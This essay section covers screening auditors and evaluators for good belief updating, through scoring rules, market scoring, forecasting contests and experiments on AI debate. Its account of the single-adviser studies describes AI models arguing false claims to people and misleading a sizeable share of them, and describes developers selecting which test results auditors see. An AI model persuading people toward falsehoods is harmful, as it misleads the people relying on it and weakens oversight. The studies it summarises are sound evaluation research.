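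*Faking in High-Stakes Personality Assessments* points out that when some applicants exaggerate more than others, it changes who gets selected. Suppose 32 of 100 applicants each raise their score by one standard deviation, and an organisation takes the top 10. If honest scores follow a bell curve and are unrelated to who exaggerates, about seven of the 10 selected will have exaggerated.

Researchers disagree about how much this harms prediction. *A Meta-Analysis of the Faking Resistance of Forced-Choice Personality Inventories* says that faking makes questionnaires less reliable and worse at predicting performance. In *The “g” in Faking*, Geiger, Olderbak and colleagues (2018) cite a meta-analysis that found no loss of predictive power, and suggest that working out the ideal answers takes cognitive ability. If they are right, a faked questionnaire could still pick out capable people, but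 it would work as a crude intelligence test.

Erceg and colleagues developed a situational judgement test as an alternative. In this kind of test, candidates are given a situation and say what they would do. This comes closer to measuring behaviour, but candidates can still choose the answer that sounds best. A staged-evidence test is harder to fake because candidates have to work out how much to change their beliefs.

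### Paying for honest reports

Scoring rules that reward honesty, as the Brier score does, are called proper. Applying one to every report removes the reward for a bad start, because Yara's false 0% now makes her first score worse by 0.98. The organisation can even keep a bonus for improvement if the bonus is small. Suppose it penalises both Brier scores and pays w times the improvement:

total = −(first score + last score) + w × (first score − last score)

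which is the same as

total = −(1 − w) × first score − (1 + w) × last score

If w is below 1, a worse first report lowers the total. The second line shows that the bonus only gives more weight to the last report, so the organisation could get the same effect by weighting the reports directly.

Fixing the reporting dates removes Zane's incentive to fake gradual updating. If he has to report on three set dates and believes 80% on all of them, entering 60%, 70% and 80% worsens his expected total score by 0.10. Set dates also prevent evaluators from holding back what they know. *Strategy-Proof Incentives for Predictions* (2018) shows that even proper scoring rules often lead people to stay silent or deceive, and recommends making later reports worth less to discourage delay. *Dynamic Belief Elicitation* (Chambers and Lambert, 2021) studies payments that, in theory, make it best for a person to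 reveal their prior, then what they expect to learn, and finally what they do learn.

The third remedy is to assign everyone the same starting probability, so that nobody can gain by lying about their own. For example, an organisation could announce that 20 of 100 similar safeguards had a flaw and measure everyone's improvement from 20%.

### Hanson's market scoring rule

The economist Robin Hanson extended the idea of an outside starting point to a whole series of people. Under the market scoring rule in Hanson's *Combinatorial Information Market Design* (2003), anyone can replace the current probability with their own, and their payment depends on how much they improve it. With Brier scores, the rule is

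payment = Brier score of the previous person's report − Brier score of the new report

Suppose Zane left the probability at 50%, which scores 0.50 whatever happens. If Yara honestly reports 70%, she can expect 0.50 − 0.42 = 0.08. If she reports 0%, she can expect 0.50 − 1.40 = −0.90. The lie used to earn her 0.98, but now she can expect to score 0.98 less by lying than by being honest. She can't make Zane's report worse, so she can only do better by improving her own.

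A person doesn't earn anything extra by splitting one change into several consecutive reports either, because each intermediate score is added once and subtracted once. Hanson (2007) shows in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation* that the total the organisation pays also depends only on the first and last reports, however many people take part.

People can lose money under this rule. If the safeguard turns out to have no flaw, Yara owes 0.48, so an employer would have to add a fixed fee large enough to cover such losses.

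The rule is also less secure when people report more than once. Yara could enter a misleading figure, wait for Zane to follow it, and then profit by correcting him. Hanson acknowledges this possibility. *Timely Information from Prediction Markets* (2020) says that people will report truthfully if each reports only once and believes the others are rational. Otherwise, according to *The Structure of Signals* (2012), it depends on how their information fits together. If two red-teamers each repeat the same attack, their results overlap and each does best by reporting first. Bluffing can be profitable when two auditors hold findings that mean little until combined. *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (2026), which uses models as traders, adds the condition that a trader must care only about the expected payoff from the current round.

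These payments depend on knowing the correct answer, which auditors often don't. *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (2023) replaces the answer with the report of another person who has more information. It proves that participants do best by reporting honestly if this person reports truthfully and has seen enough evidence. An organisation could use the results of a longer, more thorough audit in place of the answer, but auditors would then be scored against any mistakes in those results. *Evidence Markets* (2026) extends Hanson's rule to people who submit evidence along with their probabilities, which would suit auditors better than submitting probabilities alone.

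### When only the best scorers get the job

A proper scoring rule keeps people honest if their pay rises with their score, but a selector usually wants to hire only the top few, which can reward dishonest forecasts. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which one forecaster believes an event has an 80% chance and another believes it has a 90% chance. If both report honestly, the first forecaster wins only if the event doesn't happen. By reporting 95% instead, that forecaster wins if the event does happen, which raises their chance of winning, by their own estimate, from 20% to 80%. The winner of a 2017 contest to predict college basketball results described a similar strategy. He modelled what his competitors would submit, then searched for the entry most likely to win a prize.

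Witkowski and colleagues prove that no fixed rule for picking a winner always makes honesty strictly best. They instead propose a lottery in which better scores give better odds. With two people, each person's chance of winning can be one half plus half the difference between their score and the other person's, on a scale from 0 to 1 where higher is better. The forecaster who believes 80% then has a 50.5% chance of winning by being honest and a 49.4% chance by saying 95%. A selector would hardly want to hire on odds so close to even, but a second version holds a separate lottery for each question and selects whoever wins the most. With enough independent questions, it almost always finds the best forecaster.

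Simulated audit files mostly avoid this problem. The designer scores each answer against the correct revision, so a candidate can't win by gambling on the outcome.

Explaining a scoring rule in detail can make people's answers less accurate. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson, in *Belief Elicitation*, asked people to report a probability they had already been given. When participants were told in full how a popular rule would pay them, over 40% of reports were wrong. *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?* describes an experiment in which such rules did not always produce better data than simply asking. It is probably enough to tell candidates that honest answers give them the best chance, and to offer the formula to anyone who wants it.

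### Are responsive evaluators easier to mislead?

An honest candidate who readily changes their mind might still be easily misled by a persuasive model, or by a developer who chooses what they see.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested how people respond to AI-written arguments. Participants chose between a true and a false statement on a scientific topic, such as whether experts worry about creating mirror-image organisms. Some then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, each defending a different statement. Others questioned a single copy, which defended either the true statement or the false one. Afterwards, everyone chose again.

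| | Debate (92 people) | Single adviser (80 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Right before | 41.3% | 51.3% |
| Right after | 57.6% | 48.8% |
| Moved from wrong to right | 20.7% | 20.0% |
| Moved from right to wrong | 4.3% | 22.5% |
| Average confidence | 58 to 68 | 57 to 73 |

People with a single adviser changed their answers more often and gained more confidence than people who read debates, but their accuracy did not improve. A screen that rewarded willingness to change would have ranked them higher.

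The researchers also asked about people's general beliefs on each topic. Debate raised accuracy from 20% to 44% among people whose general belief was wrong, and from 62% to 70% among those whose belief was right. The groups were too small for either gain to be statistically significant, and people whose belief was wrong still did worse than guessing after the debate.

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) ran a similar experiment on claims about COVID-19 in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*. They recruited 34 people with mainstream views and 34 sceptics, who judged claims in 448 debates and 448 sessions with a single adviser. Debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while a single adviser left it roughly unchanged (61.4% before, 60.0% after).

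The results also show when responsiveness is dangerous. The next table separates judges who began with low confidence in their answer (0 to 40 out of 100) from those who began with high confidence (70 to 100).

| | Wrong at first, then corrected | Right at first, then misled |
|---|---|---|
| Single adviser, low confidence | 53.6% | 40.7% |
| Single adviser, high confidence | 41.9% | 26.7% |
| Debate, low confidence | 61.5% | 11.8% |
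| Debate, high confidence | 33.3% | 13.1% |

With a single adviser, the unsure judges were easier to correct and also easier to mislead, as the objection predicts. In debates they were much easier to correct but no easier to mislead. This is only indirect evidence about responsive people, because someone can be unsure about one claim without having a lasting tendency to change their mind. Still, it suggests that an organisation can protect responsive people from being misled by having someone argue the other side.

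Letting people check the facts themselves may not be enough. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, had 106 freelancers assess GPT-4's answers to questions about law, surgery and an invented language. The participants knew the model was usually right. After about 20 minutes of online research, they had become more confident in its answers even when the answers were wrong, though the increase was smaller than for correct answers. Their final accuracy was 73 to 74%, no better than the 75% they would have got by accepting every answer. Half of them received research questions written by GPT-4, which didn't help. When GPT-4's answer was wrong, experts thought only 39% of its research questions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the truth.

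Many participants who found no contradictions took this as confirmation that the model was right. That is reasonable only to the extent that their search would have exposed an error. If a non-expert would find a contradiction in 20% of the cases where the model is wrong, and never when it is right, finding none should raise their confidence that the model is right from 75% to just 79%.

Model judges vary more than the human averages suggest. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, reading debates raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, which could be chance, and the small open model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72% to 48%. The researchers also instructed Claude Sonnet 4 to hold a true or a false general belief. A single adviser moved the model away from the belief it had been given, so its accuracy rose from 11% to 21% when the belief was false and fell from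 92% to 75% when it was true. Debate moved it slightly further towards the given belief in both cases. Some of this may reflect obedience to the instructions, and stronger models might behave differently, so a selector should test the model that will do the judging.

### Evidence and pressure

Evidence for a claim is something that would be less likely to appear if the claim were false. Pressure is anything else that changes people's minds, such as repetition, a confident tone or the prospect of an awkward meeting. Pressure is about as likely to appear whether the claim is true or false (its likelihood ratio is close to 1), so someone who updates well hardly changes their mind in response to it.

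The distinction is harder to draw when the facts are true but somebody has selected them. Suppose a sound safeguard passes 90% of tests and a weak one passes 50%. An auditor who thinks a safeguard is equally likely to be sound or weak sees three passes. If the developer ran only those three tests, the likelihood ratio is 1.8³, or about 5.8, and the auditor should be 85% confident that the safeguard is sound. But if the developer ran ten tests and showed only three that passed, the auditor should be only 51% confident, because even a weak safeguard passes at least three tests out of ten 95% of the time.

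Good updating therefore includes asking how the evidence reached you. Responding to evidence doesn't make someone who does this easier to mislead. The objection that a test favours people who are easily swayed does hold when every document in the test is honest and complete, because a candidate can then do well by taking everything at face value.

### Adding misleading evidence to the test

A selector can include some files that mislead in the ways real evidence can. One document might repeat an earlier finding in stronger language, so candidates should not revise their beliefs. Another might report three successful tests and mention in a footnote that ten were run. A third might withdraw an earlier finding, so candidates should return to the beliefs they would have held without it. The instructions should warn that some documents are unreliable, since candidates who assume good faith in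 an exam may not do so at work.

Some files should also contain honest evidence that happens to point the wrong way, and candidates who follow it should get full marks.

To measure resistance to persuasion, the selector can have an adviser argue against each candidate's first answer, sometimes correctly and sometimes not. The useful figure is the difference between how often the candidate gives way in the two situations. Rahman and colleagues' results for single advisers show how it works:

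| | Gave way to a correct adviser | Gave way to a wrong adviser | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All judges | 74.7% | 50.7% | 24.0 |
| Mainstream views | 77.5% | 60.5% | 17.0 |
| Sceptical views | 72.1% | 39.1% | 33.0 |

Judges with mainstream views gave way more often in both situations, but the sceptics were better at telling good arguments from bad ones. Someone who always or never gives way scores zero on this measure.

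The measure needs many cases. With ten arguments of each kind, the estimate for a candidate whose true difference is 24 points has a standard error of about 21 points, so chance could easily hide the difference. Asking for probabilities instead of verdicts would yield more information per case. The adviser's correct and incorrect arguments should also match in length and style, or candidates may learn to spot the incorrect ones by their wording.

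### What selection does to the pool

Choosing people with the same test can make them more alike, which reduces the benefit of averaging their answers. In the earlier example, averaging five evaluators whose errors had a correlation of 0.5 cut the squared error from 1 to 0.6. Suppose a screen lowers each person's squared error by 10% but raises the correlation to 0.7. The panel's squared error is then 0.9 × (0.7 + 0.3/5), or about 0.68, which is worse than 0.6 even though each member is more accurate.

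Carro and colleagues found signs of this in panels of model judges. When seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 discussed a debate, their accuracy fell from 51% to 48%, which could be chance. Panels of seven drawn from several models improved from 58% to 64%. The mixed panels also had varied demographic personas, so the variety of models may not explain all of the improvement.

A screen can also have an adverse impact, meaning it passes one group much less often than another even though it applies the same standard to everyone. The risk is greater for tests that track general intelligence, because average scores on them often differ between demographic groups. If two groups' averages differ by half a standard deviation and 20% of the higher-scoring group pass, only 9% of the other group will. A common rule of thumb in American hiring treats a pass rate below four-fifths of the highest group's as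 a warning sign, and in this example the ratio is less than half.

Nobody seems to have published such figures for staged-evidence tests. These tests call for some of the same skills as intelligence tests, including a feel for proportions, so an organisation should compare pass rates during its pilot. It can reduce the risk by allowing calculators and generous time limits, since speed at arithmetic matters little in an audit. It should also drop any part that doesn't predict how well people do the work.

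Screening for updating can also remove stubborn people who are right. Resisting other people's opinions is at best weak evidence of accuracy, but a dissenter may know something the rest of the panel doesn't. In Carro and colleagues' three-judge panels of identical models, judges in the minority abandoned a correct answer 26% of the time and a wrong one 18% of the time. In mixed panels, they abandoned a correct answer 19% of the time and a wrong one 26% of the time, though with three judges this reversal could be chance. Requiring a consensus raised the rate at which minority judges switched from 25% to 54%.

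A well-designed test doesn't penalise people for holding an unusual view, because it scores their revisions from wherever they start. The risk is in informal judgements, such as when an interviewer marks a candidate down for refusing to concede a point. To preserve minority views, an organisation can collect probabilities before any discussion and publish dissents alongside the panel's conclusion. It could also reserve a place or two for people who did poorly on the updating test but have a record of finding flaws that others missed.
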